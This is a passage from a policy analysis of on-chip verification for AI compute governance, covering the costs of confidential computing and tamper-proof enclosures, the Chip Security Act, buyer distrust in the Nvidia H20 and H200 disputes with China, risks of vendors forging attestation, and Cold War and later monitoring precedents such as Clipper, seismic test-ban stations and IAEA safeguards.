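The training rows are the least reliable, because they extrapolate from a test on eight GPUs to a cluster of 100,000. Big training runs also send data between machines, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Nvidia's protected mode blocks that route, so the data has to pass through the memory of both host computers. In their tests, the encrypted path between host and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, while a 400-gigabit network link, common in large clusters, can carry 50. The real loss in a large training run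 could therefore be much higher than 12 per cent. A newer standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines may remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers in the test did not support it.

### Sealed enclosures and extra processors

The costs of flexHEG are much harder to estimate because nobody sells one. An enclosure for today's hottest chips would probably need liquid cooling, with its own pumps and connections. The development estimate of 18 months to four years comes from people who study such devices but have not built one at this scale. That range includes the roughly three years Nvidia reportedly needs for any major design change. A maker that started at the right point in its design cycle might therefore lose little time, but one that started late would have to wait for the next generation.

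Repairs could cost more than parts, because technicians cannot swap a failed chip inside a sealed box. If the maker included one spare chip for every eight, each working chip would cost $3,750 more, or 12.5 per cent. Other arrangements, such as letting a trusted repair centre open and reseal the box, may be cheaper but would keep machines out of use for longer.

The engineering cost per chip depends on how many chips are made. A $200 million design programme would add $200 to the cost of each chip if a million were made, and $2,000 if 100,000 were made.

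The guarantee processor might also slow the chips, since it would check and encrypt the data passing between them. The Blackwell results are the closest available evidence, but only a rough guide. A processor designed for the task could be faster than Nvidia's current encryption, or it could be slower because it would check the traffic as well as encrypt it.

### Who would pay

The Chip Security Act would put most of the cost of an on-chip check on companies, and CBO's estimate leaves that cost out. CBO does count one mandate on private companies, a requirement to hand over information about exported chips when asked, which also applies to firms that need no export licence. It expects companies to have this information already and to comply for less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which the law treats a mandate as expensive. CBO also expects the Commerce Department to deny more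 licences, but it does not estimate the value of the sales that companies would lose.

A maker could try to pass its costs to foreign customers, since the Act covers chips sent abroad, but a location check costs too little for this to matter much. If regulators later required the protected mode on exports, the same GPU would do less work in a Malaysian data centre than in a Texan one, and the Malaysian buyer would probably demand a lower price. A treaty could spread the slowdown more evenly. If American and Chinese developers both lost 12 per cent of their training speed, neither would fall behind the other, so they might accept the loss more readily than under a one-sided export rule.

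### Whether privacy customers would pay anyway

If customers already wanted confidential computing for their own reasons, verification could share its cost. There is some evidence of such demand. Chrapek and colleagues argue that security needs slow the adoption of language models in health care and finance, and point to companies that have banned employees from using them. A hospital that rents GPUs may accept a 3 per cent slowdown to keep patient records from the cloud operator. The operator would need to charge 3.1 per cent more to earn the same revenue from the same GPUs, which seems modest for a customer that could not otherwise use the service.

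That argument is weaker for training, where the operator would have to charge about 13 per cent more. The largest developers often control the machines they train on, so they have less need for protection from an outside operator, though they might still want it against thieves and disloyal staff. A treaty on AI development would focus most on these training jobs, for which private demand is weakest and the overhead highest.

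Some customers who want privacy may not need protected GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues found that protected Intel processors could sometimes serve models more cheaply than protected H100s. Customers who pay for privacy have also not agreed to pay for an enclosure that the owner cannot open or for reports to a foreign government.

Location checks also have a commercial use, since a bank or hospital that must keep its data in one country may want proof of where the chips are. According to Infobae, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to monitor chip performance, well before requiring any customer to use it for export audits. A chipmaker that builds location checks into a product its customers use anyway pays little extra for them.

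### The missing figures

Nvidia could publish how many engineers its tracking software needed, and cloud companies know how much more customers pay for protected GPUs and how many choose them. Without those figures, claims that commercial demand is strong, or that a location check would be a heavy burden on chip makers, are mostly guesses.

Another group should repeat the Blackwell tests, ideally one with no commercial interest in the results. It should train the same model on at least several hundred machines, with protection on and off, and include the time needed for attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. The cost of an enclosure will stay uncertain until someone builds a batch and runs it long enough for parts to fail.

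The first assessment under the Act should produce some official figures on the cheaper features, because the amendment text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) requires the Commerce Department to recommend a cost-effective set of mechanisms. The department could add a speed test to that assessment without waiting for the later study of enhanced mechanisms.

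## Whether required features make buyers distrust the chips

Even a location check that barely slows a chip could lose the chipmaker a sale if the buyer suspects that Washington controls it. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American technology trade association, makes this argument in DQ India. He calls foreign worries about the security and privacy of American technology unfounded, but expects a tracking mandate to add to them. He writes that some governments are already looking to replace American software with open-source programs and others have banned certain American products from official use. He expects Chinese companies to market their products as free of tracking if the Chip Security Act passes.

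Buyers who dislike the mandate itself will dislike a well-tested one in 2030 about as much as a rushed one in 2027, so Flynn's argument is a reason never to require the features and only a weak reason to wait. Timing matters more in CSIS's version of the argument, which is that premature controls might make chips hotter, slower or less reliable and so give buyers a real reason to complain.

### The H20 dispute

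The main evidence comes from China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker data-centre chip, for the Chinese market. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale, then reversed itself in the summer of 2025. A few weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, Associated Press, 2025). The regulator asked the company to explain the risks and submit proof (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

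Beijing's public case relied heavily on what Americans had said. The regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The Chip Security Act was then 11 weeks old and far from becoming law. But Transformer noted that the White House had also called that month for the government to explore location verification on advanced chips, so support for the idea extended beyond a few members of Congress.

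Nvidia responded publicly with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its GPUs contained any of these things and argued that they never should, since a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The post was lobbying as well as reassurance to Beijing, since Nvidia aimed much of it at Washington, where it said "some pundits and policymakers" wanted such controls.

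The post barely covers location checks that cannot stop the chip. Nvidia accepted optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, and objected to controls wired into the hardware. Its own location feature met that standard in December 2025, when TRT World described it as an optional update that customers could install. A year later, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would make its tracking software compulsory for some cloud customers abroad. Those customers will know about the tracking, but they will have to consent to it to do business with Nvidia.

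A denial was unlikely to satisfy a suspicious regulator that had asked for proof. A maker cannot easily prove that a function is absent if outsiders cannot inspect its firmware. IBM's researchers faced the same obstacle when they studied the H100.

By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest against using it for government or national security work. The notices had gone out over "the past few weeks", so some may have preceded Nvidia's reply, or even the summons.

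### Why Chinese sales fell short

Chinese distrust, Beijing's support for its own chip makers and American export rules could all have reduced Nvidia's sales. Later events involving the H200, a more powerful chip, help to separate their effects.

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to US customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass third-party tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. H200s imported into the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff. These rules held sales down, but they do not explain why about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to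 enter the mainland. Beijing had restricted imports while encouraging technology companies to use domestic processors.

In July 2026 Beijing was considering letting Chinese companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). That means the companies had asked for more than 400,000 chips from NVIDIA, which their regulator had accused a year earlier.

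Even buyers with military ties kept buying Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting access to them. According to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October, or about $61,500 per chip. The chips were for its management school, so the purchase is poor evidence of what the university would trust in a weapons laboratory. The university also signed five contracts that year to rent computing on H200s and other powerful Nvidia chips.

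Customers' own distrust therefore explains little of the shortfall. The Chinese government's motives are harder to separate. Limiting imports serves industrial policy by protecting the market for Chinese chips, but it also limits how many Chinese computers would stop working if Washington ever found a way to disable them. The advice against using the H20 for state work looks like a real security concern, and an American agency would probably give the same advice about a Chinese chip. Industrial policy seems the better explanation for the general commercial market, where companies wanted hundreds of thousands of H200s and Beijing held them back.

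Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them and has not explained why, so outsiders cannot tell whether buyers' distrust was a reason.

The episode partly supports the case against a mandate, because American proposals gave Beijing a public justification, whatever its real reasons were. CSIS also expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach. But Beijing found its justification before Congress had required anything, so dropping the Act now would not remove it.

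### Buyers elsewhere

The relevant buyers for judging which sales a mandate might prevent are in places such as Germany, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, where the customer and the US government both want the sale to go ahead. China is a poor guide because the Act exists partly to keep advanced chips out of the country, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there.

CSIS compares these buyers to countries considering the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have walked back or reconsidered purchases, partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. They were also weighing rising costs and wanted strategic independence, so the example does not show how much the software mattered. A country can buy a European fighter instead of an F-35, but a cloud company that gives up Nvidia may have to accept a weaker chip. CSIS thinks suppliers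 in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by appearing more neutral, even without a technical advantage. Buyers of a Chinese chip sold as "tracking-free" would have to trust Beijing instead of Washington, which many governments would find no easier.

Neither CSIS nor Flynn names a customer that refused an AI chip because of a location check.

Supporters of the Act predict the opposite effect. Its lead sponsors, Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 20 March 2026 that "no tool is foolproof" but that new methods against diversion would help American companies "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). Six technology-tracking firms, which could sell more of their services if the bill passed, endorsed it in June, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China*.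 GeoComply, which sells location verification, had urged Congress in February to pass it. Their support is good evidence that companies are ready to sell the technology, but little evidence of whether foreign buyers want it.

Southeast Asia is the obvious place to test the sponsors' prediction. The Commerce Department's November licence rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which Washington considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). Proof that chips had not been moved would address that risk, but not the problem of Chinese companies renting them.

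At least one of these governments wants more information about chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". He has asked Washington for a list of importers so that Malaysia can register the equipment and monitor whether anyone ships it elsewhere. This gives the sponsors some support, although a list of names is much less intrusive than a signal from inside each chip, and Malaysia would hold the list itself.

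The two predictions can both be right, in different countries. Suppose buyers in each of two countries want 100,000 chips, and a mandate leads them to cancel a tenth of their orders. In the first country, the Commerce Department will license only 20,000 chips without verification but 60,000 with it. Sales there triple, because the remaining 90,000 orders still exceed the licences. The second country needs no licences, so verification brings it no benefit and sales fall to 90,000. Overall, the maker sells 30,000 more chips, but it would sell 10,000 fewer if the department granted no extra licences. The sponsors' prediction therefore depends on whether the department grants more licences once the checks are in place. The department could also limit the loss in the second country, because the Act would let it set lighter requirements for some regions.

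The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers the distrust argument by contrasting the Act with the Clipper chip, which it describes as a classified government programme with secret algorithms. It argues that companies would run the Act's checks themselves. But this might not reassure foreign buyers who know that the Act would let the Commerce Department keep its own records of exported chips.

### When a rival designed the chip

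Buyers of exported chips can tolerate some doubt about the American government because the chips are still useful to them. Doubt is harder to tolerate in mutual verification, because a state relies on the other side's chips as evidence, and a rival company may also have designed the chips in the state's own data centres.

A Chinese inspector reading reports from an American data centre has good reason to fear that the American chip maker will forge them. The maker certifies the keys, and according to the MIRI fellow's June 2026 post on trusted execution environments, anyone who can certify a new key can in principle produce a valid report without a real chip and fill it with whatever measurements they like.

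The maker could therefore deceive the inspector without touching any hardware in the data centre:

1. It creates a new pair of keys on an ordinary computer.
2. It signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine AI chip.
3. The computer answers the inspector's challenges with reports of approved software.
4. The real chips do the forbidden work.

Every attestation check succeeds. The American government might be able to order the maker to do this, or a spy inside the company might do it for someone else. The fellow concludes that states would probably not accept relying only on vendors headquartered in one country.

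She nevertheless calls hardware auditability, meaning whether outsiders can check how a chip was designed and made, the biggest problem, because chips are harder to check than software. If a developer publishes a program's source code and fixes every tool and setting used to build it, anyone can rebuild the program, compare its hash with the one in the attestation report, and see whether the chip is running that code. Users can't rebuild a chip this way, and its design, supply chain and manufacture are all closed to them. If one auditor gets into the factory, everyone else has to trust that auditor. Attestation then shifts trust from the data centre's operator to the chip's vendor without reducing it.

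The post is one fellow's work and does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views, but the experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed also listed untrusted supply chains among the obstacles to relying on AI chips. The ranking also makes sense because a hidden circuit could leak any key, even if the two states had agreed on a careful way to create it.

### Partial remedies

The fellow names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that publish security chip designs for anyone to examine, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Caliptra suits AI chips because engineers can build its root of trust into a larger data-centre processor. She observes that components shared by parties who distrust each other, such as encryption algorithms, tend to become public goods. Chinese and American engineers could both study an open root of trust for years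 before either government relied on it. However, the rest of the AI chip would remain closed, and publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it.

The states could check the factory by jointly scanning random samples, as Petrie and colleagues propose for the guarantee processor. Scanning a small root of trust would be much easier than scanning a whole AI chip with billions of transistors. But a scan cannot show whether someone kept a copy of a key, since copying it leaves no mark on the chip.

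Keys from several parties make that copying less useful. The fellow suggests this only in general terms, but two states might put an American and a Chinese key in each chip and accept a report only if both keys had signed it. An American maker could no longer forge reports on an ordinary computer without the Chinese key, and China could not invent a report accusing the Americans of cheating without the American key. The chips would still be in American buildings, where engineers could try to extract the Chinese key, and the states would need to supervise each other when the keys were installed.

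The fellow also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture. The factory then has no separate secret to generate and copy. Someone still has to record which identities belong to genuine chips, so the states would need to watch that step together.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose reducing how much hardware anyone has to trust. They would rely on narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres, and a mutually verified data centre that can run checks without exposing secrets, rather than on the AI chips. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. A narrow device is easier to examine than an AI chip, though each state still has to be satisfied that the other has not tampered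 with it.

### Orders and acceptance tests

Nvidia's new rule requiring cloud companies abroad to install Fleet Intelligence should provide the first sales figures useful for judging whether required features make buyers distrust the chips. Nvidia could compare these companies' orders over the next year with orders from foreign customers that do not have to install it. It would have to leave out the five countries that now need licences, because the licence rules changed in the same month. Much of the data could be available before the Act's final rule is due.

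Orders alone could mislead while Nvidia's chips are scarce, since a buyer with no good alternative may accept tracking but resent it. Nvidia should also count customers who switch suppliers or demand contract terms limiting who sees the data. If orders and these counts barely changed, it would be hard to argue that a location check drives buyers away. A sharp fall in orders concentrated among the tracked customers would support that claim. A company's requirement may provoke less suspicion than a law does, so the comparison would be worth repeating after a mandate.

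Purchases are very weak evidence that governments would trust the chips for mutual verification, because a government may buy a chip for ordinary computing but never accept its reports as evidence. Stronger evidence would be a government agreeing to rely on reports from a root of trust that its rival helped design, after its own laboratories had examined the circuits and helped create the keys. A government that refused should have to say whether it objected to the design, the factory or the keys, since each objection would take different work to resolve.

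## Whether failed monitoring technologies set back later verification

Buyers who distrust the first verification features might also reject later, better ones, and the case for waiting depends on this. Nobody can test it on AI chips, but governments have argued about monitoring devices since the 1950s, and some of those devices failed or came under suspicion long enough ago that we know what happened next. An American encryption chip with a government key and a system for checking nuclear warhead material that no treaty ever used both seem to support the claim. Three other episodes seem to contradict it, because better monitoring followed the dispute over seismic stations, the dispute over bomb yields, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

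### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones and other equipment. Officials would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. When two Clipper phones connected, they also sent data that agents with a wiretap order could use to work out the key to that call. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how, after AT&T announced a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption in 1992, the National Security Agency (NSA) quickly drew up an alternative that allowed wiretaps. AT&T adopted it, and in return the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Export rules also put pressure on other makers, who needed an arms licence to export strong encryption but could freely export products with the escrow chip.

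The NSA gave Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a sample of a related device and agreed that he could publish his results. In 1994 he showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its "basic design objective" and that private use was voluntary. The technology did meet that objective when users left the device alone, but the people police wanted to wiretap might tamper with it.

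AT&T was the only company that sold a full Clipper product. The government then tried several new schemes, called "key recovery", but gave up by the end of the 1990s and relaxed the export rules. Officials have kept asking for access in other ways. In 2016, for example, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when it found another way in. But the United States has not put a government key into commercial encryption since Clipper.

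People who argue for waiting would expect this pattern, but Blaze doubts that his finding caused it. He thinks it may have sped up Clipper's end, and that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. A growing store of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Critics raised such objections almost as soon as the government announced the chip, a year before anyone found the flaw. The police also needed escrow less than they had feared. According to the wiretap report for 2010, investigators met encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence.

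Still, Clipper's 1994 failure resurfaced three decades later in an argument about a very different device. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025, within days of the Chip Security Act's introduction, that critics were comparing location checks to Clipper, although location checks don't read anyone's messages. The comparison had little effect on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill unanimously.

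### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to design a way for inspectors to confirm that plutonium taken out of weapons programmes stayed out. Ordinary measurements would have revealed secrets about warhead design. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes the solution, called an information barrier. The host would place a sealed container inside a closed measuring box, and the inspector would see only a green or red light in answer to each of three questions:

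1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Does its mass exceed a threshold agreed for that site?

The box would disable itself if anyone opened it. The proposed FlexHEG hardware is similarly meant to show a verifier that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing anything else about the run.

The parties found it harder to agree on who should supply the box. If the IAEA supplied it, American and Russian experts would examine it using secret methods. They might reject it without explaining why or returning it, and if they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The working group decided that all three parties should jointly design, build, test and keep authenticating the equipment, but the initiative ended in 2002 before they could do so.

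Accounts differ on how close the Trilateral Initiative came to an agreement. In *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008), Shea says that Russia and the United States were on the brink of concluding a model verification agreement in November 2001, and quotes the working group's final report that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative and had reason to defend its work. Mayhew thinks political support ran out before the technical and legal arrangements were complete, and says that equipment authentication, cost and the rules for making the removal irreversible were still unsettled. Both blame politics for the initiative's end. President Bush's administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and President Putin's was less supportive than its predecessor. In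 a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn attention away from the initiative.

American and Russian laboratories kept working on the box and tested a prototype as late as 2010. Britain and Norway began building their own information barriers in 2007. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who has studied the initiative, says the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones. But no treaty has used the system, including New START, the US–Russian arms treaty of 2010.

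This case is poor evidence that failure discredits verification, since the box never failed and the governments praised the project as they dropped it. Mayhew concludes instead that technical work should continue after politicians lose interest, so that a system is ready when they want one again. That supports early research on chip verification but not early sales, because the prototype improved for eight years after 2002 without anyone depending on it.

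### Seismic stations and the test ban

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea were easy to detect, but underground explosions were difficult because their seismic waves can look like those of an earthquake. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the scientists had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, a small American one in 1957. The scientists recommended a world network of 160 to 170 control posts, which they thought could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes comparable to an explosion of 5 kilotons or more.

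Confidence in the network collapsed within months. American officials said in January 1959 that new tests in Nevada had raised the estimated threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20. An Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. A physicist at RAND calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat on it.

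In late 1962 the Soviet Union proposed sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", to replace foreign staff and inspections. Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had already examined the idea in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He estimated that 100 unmanned stations would cut unidentified Soviet events above 2 kilotons from 75 a year to perhaps 20, and that 6 to 10 well-placed stations might achieve half that reduction. He thought engineers could almost certainly make the boxes tamper-proof. But the Soviets could install them so that an explosion looked like an earthquake, and without inspection the boxes would become "a source of suspicion" about the whole system. If one station in ten was badly installed, ten random visits a year would have about two chances in three of exposing the trick.

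A smuggler who leaves a chip's key on a computer in Kuala Lumpur would use the method Wiesner feared, in which the sealed device works properly but in the wrong surroundings.

By the end of January 1963 the United States thought seven boxes might be enough, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Washington cut its demand for inspections to seven that February, and Moscow said it might agree to two or three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In July the negotiators settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

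Richards and Zavales show that the doubts were badly exaggerated. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the Soviet Union and China had about zero earthquakes a year, rather than 100 to 500, that were indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Hiding a bomb in a cavity also proved much less practical than people had feared in 1963. Even without the Geneva network, monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s. With the network, it would have been about ten times better than that standard.

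The doubts led to funding for much of this improvement. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and Congress provided roughly that much. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations.

The original method of telling explosions from earthquakes turned out to be faulty. It relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, which background noise often hid. From 1963 onwards, researchers developed a better method, based on the finding that an explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong deep waves. If governments had built the Geneva network in 1960, it would have started with the faulty method, but analysts could probably have switched to the better one without replacing most of the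 stations. A location check on AI chips could be improved in the same way, unless the flaw was in the chip's root of trust.

But the improvement came too late for the treaty. Negotiators did not resume sustained work on a comprehensive ban until 1994 and finished the text in 1996. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, the same number as the 1960 design. So an unproven technology may have delayed a comprehensive ban for a generation, even though it had never been used and so had never failed. Early deployment would have avoided that delay.

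Soviet resistance to inspections may explain the partial treaty better than the limits of seismology do. The Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* says that Kennedy settled for the partial treaty because General Secretary Khrushchev resisted on-site inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American record of a 1963 meeting, calls the number of inspections "the key item in the negotiations". Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators opposed a full ban. But the Soviet and seismological explanations overlap, because Washington wanted inspections partly to make up for instruments it did not trust.

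Some of the damage may have come from the partial treaty's success. Radioactive fallout had been the first public argument for a ban, and the treaty greatly reduced fallout while weapons development continued underground. Lawmakers who get a working location check might likewise lose interest in the harder problem of verifying what chips compute.

### Estimating Soviet bomb yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic readings, and some of the estimates were above the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviets were breaking the treaty. It criticised the Carter administration for changing the calculation in 1977 in a way that lowered the estimates, some of which had been around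 300 kilotons.

The formulas that Richards and Zavales give show how an honest test could look like cheating. Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithms are to base 10:

- for the Nevada site, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*;
- for the main Soviet site, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

A 150-kiloton Soviet test would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. Putting 6.08 into the Nevada formula gives log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, which is roughly 470 kilotons, three times the 150-kiloton limit. The same bomb gives a stronger signal at the Soviet site because the rock there differs and the waves lose less energy as they travel.

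The Soviets had offered evidence of this long before the treaty. In March 1960 they set off 660 tons of conventional explosive in Central Asia and said its signal matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter of RAND rejected the claim because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Richards and Zavales say a modern seismologist would expect the two explosions to have about the same magnitude, so the claim was probably right, but the Americans had no way to check it.

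The Reagan administration rejected the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty over verification, then began negotiating new protocols in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. That year, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva, and the two governments decided to settle the verification dispute by experiment. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They compared seismic estimates with those from a direct method, which times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Both countries ratified the treaty, with new verification protocols, in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the experiments.

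Better relations also explain the result. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the event to the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) notes that both countries had observed the two unratified treaties since 1977, and says that the negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. It also accuses some participants of misusing technical arguments to keep nuclear testing going. One author worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned against testing, so the paper was not neutral either. If its accusation is right, much of the doubt would have faded once officials no longer had a use for it, with or without an experiment.

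The experiment still let each side see the other's method work on a bomb whose size it could measure for itself, which an American study could not have done. Rival states could test chips the same way, with each bringing its own equipment to the other's data centre, measuring one agreed training run and comparing the result with the chips' signed reports.

### Safeguards after Iraq

Of the five cases, only Iraq involved a monitoring system that was in regular use and missed what it was supposed to prevent. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers, and its inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors had been visiting.

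The inspections in Iraq did roughly what the rules required, which was to confirm that declared material stayed where it should. They revealed little about buildings that Iraq had not declared. Attestation that covers only part of a data centre likewise reveals little about the rest.

Governments responded by giving the agency more power. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1993 the agency began a reform programme. The board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, and must admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but acceptance is voluntary, and some countries with nuclear facilities,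 including Brazil, have not accepted one.

The reform had other causes besides Iraq. In 1992 the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and in 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Governments were also preparing for a 1995 conference to decide whether to extend the treaty. But the failure in Iraq did not persuade governments that inspection was useless.

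By 1991 the IAEA had been operating for 34 years. It had a staff, a budget and a treaty that nearly every government wanted to keep. A chip verification system that failed in its first year would not have that support.

### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Who wanted the monitoring | What went wrong | Other options at the time | Position about 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | One government; industry and researchers opposed it | A researcher published a way round it | Cheap software encryption for users; other ways to investigate for the police | No successor in use |
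| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Both states at first | Nothing failed, but political support ended | Leaving the material unmonitored | Prototype tested, never used |
| Seismic stations, 1958–63 | Both sides, on different terms | Exaggerated doubts about detection | A partial ban that did not need the stations | Much better seismology, but no comprehensive ban |
| Soviet yield estimates, 1974–90 | Both sides, from 1987 | A Nevada formula overstated Soviet tests | Direct measurement at the test site | Joint experiment and ratified protocols |
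| Safeguards in Iraq, 1991 | Nearly all governments | Inspectors missed a secret programme | None of similar reach | Wider powers under the Additional Protocol |

The outcome depended partly on who imposed the monitoring. Clipper was the only device that one government imposed on people who had not agreed to be monitored, and the only one whose flaws its opponents welcomed. The Chip Security Act is similar, since it also uses export rules as leverage and foreign buyers did not ask for it. If a location check failed embarrassingly, buyers might well resist the next American export control on chips. A treaty between rival states would have different supporters. None of the five cases shows a failed one-sided control damaging a later agreement between equals, so they offer no precedent for assuming that a scandal over smuggled chips would ruin the prospects of a treaty, though they don't rule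 it out.

Whether anyone hid the flaw seems to have mattered less, but the evidence is thin. Clipper's designers kept much of its design secret, and its defenders played down the flaw once it was public. The American scientists of 1959 published their own best idea for cheating, which hurt the talks badly but also led to the research that made cheating harder. None of the cases clearly involved officials knowingly concealing a serious flaw. That is probably the most damaging thing a chip maker could do, so the lack of such a case is a large gap in the evidence.

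The monitoring was easy to drop because there was a less burdensome alternative. Telephone buyers could use software encryption, and the partial test ban addressed fallout without monitoring stations in foreign countries. Exporters also have an alternative to location checks, because the Act accepts on-site audits. If location checks failed, the Commerce Department might send more inspectors instead. That would keep export enforcement going but give chip makers less reason to improve their hardware.

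Whether the parties still wanted an agreement fits the results best. Governments repaired the safeguards system and the yield treaty because they still wanted them, and the Trilateral Initiative ended when two new presidents did not want it. This explanation becomes circular, however, if the only evidence that governments wanted an agreement is that they made one. The yield treaty has separate evidence, because both sides obeyed it for years before ratifying it. The test ban is a partial exception, because Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a comprehensive ban and still failed to get one. Doubts about verification can therefore block a treaty that leaders want, at least when their legislatures or generals do not want it.

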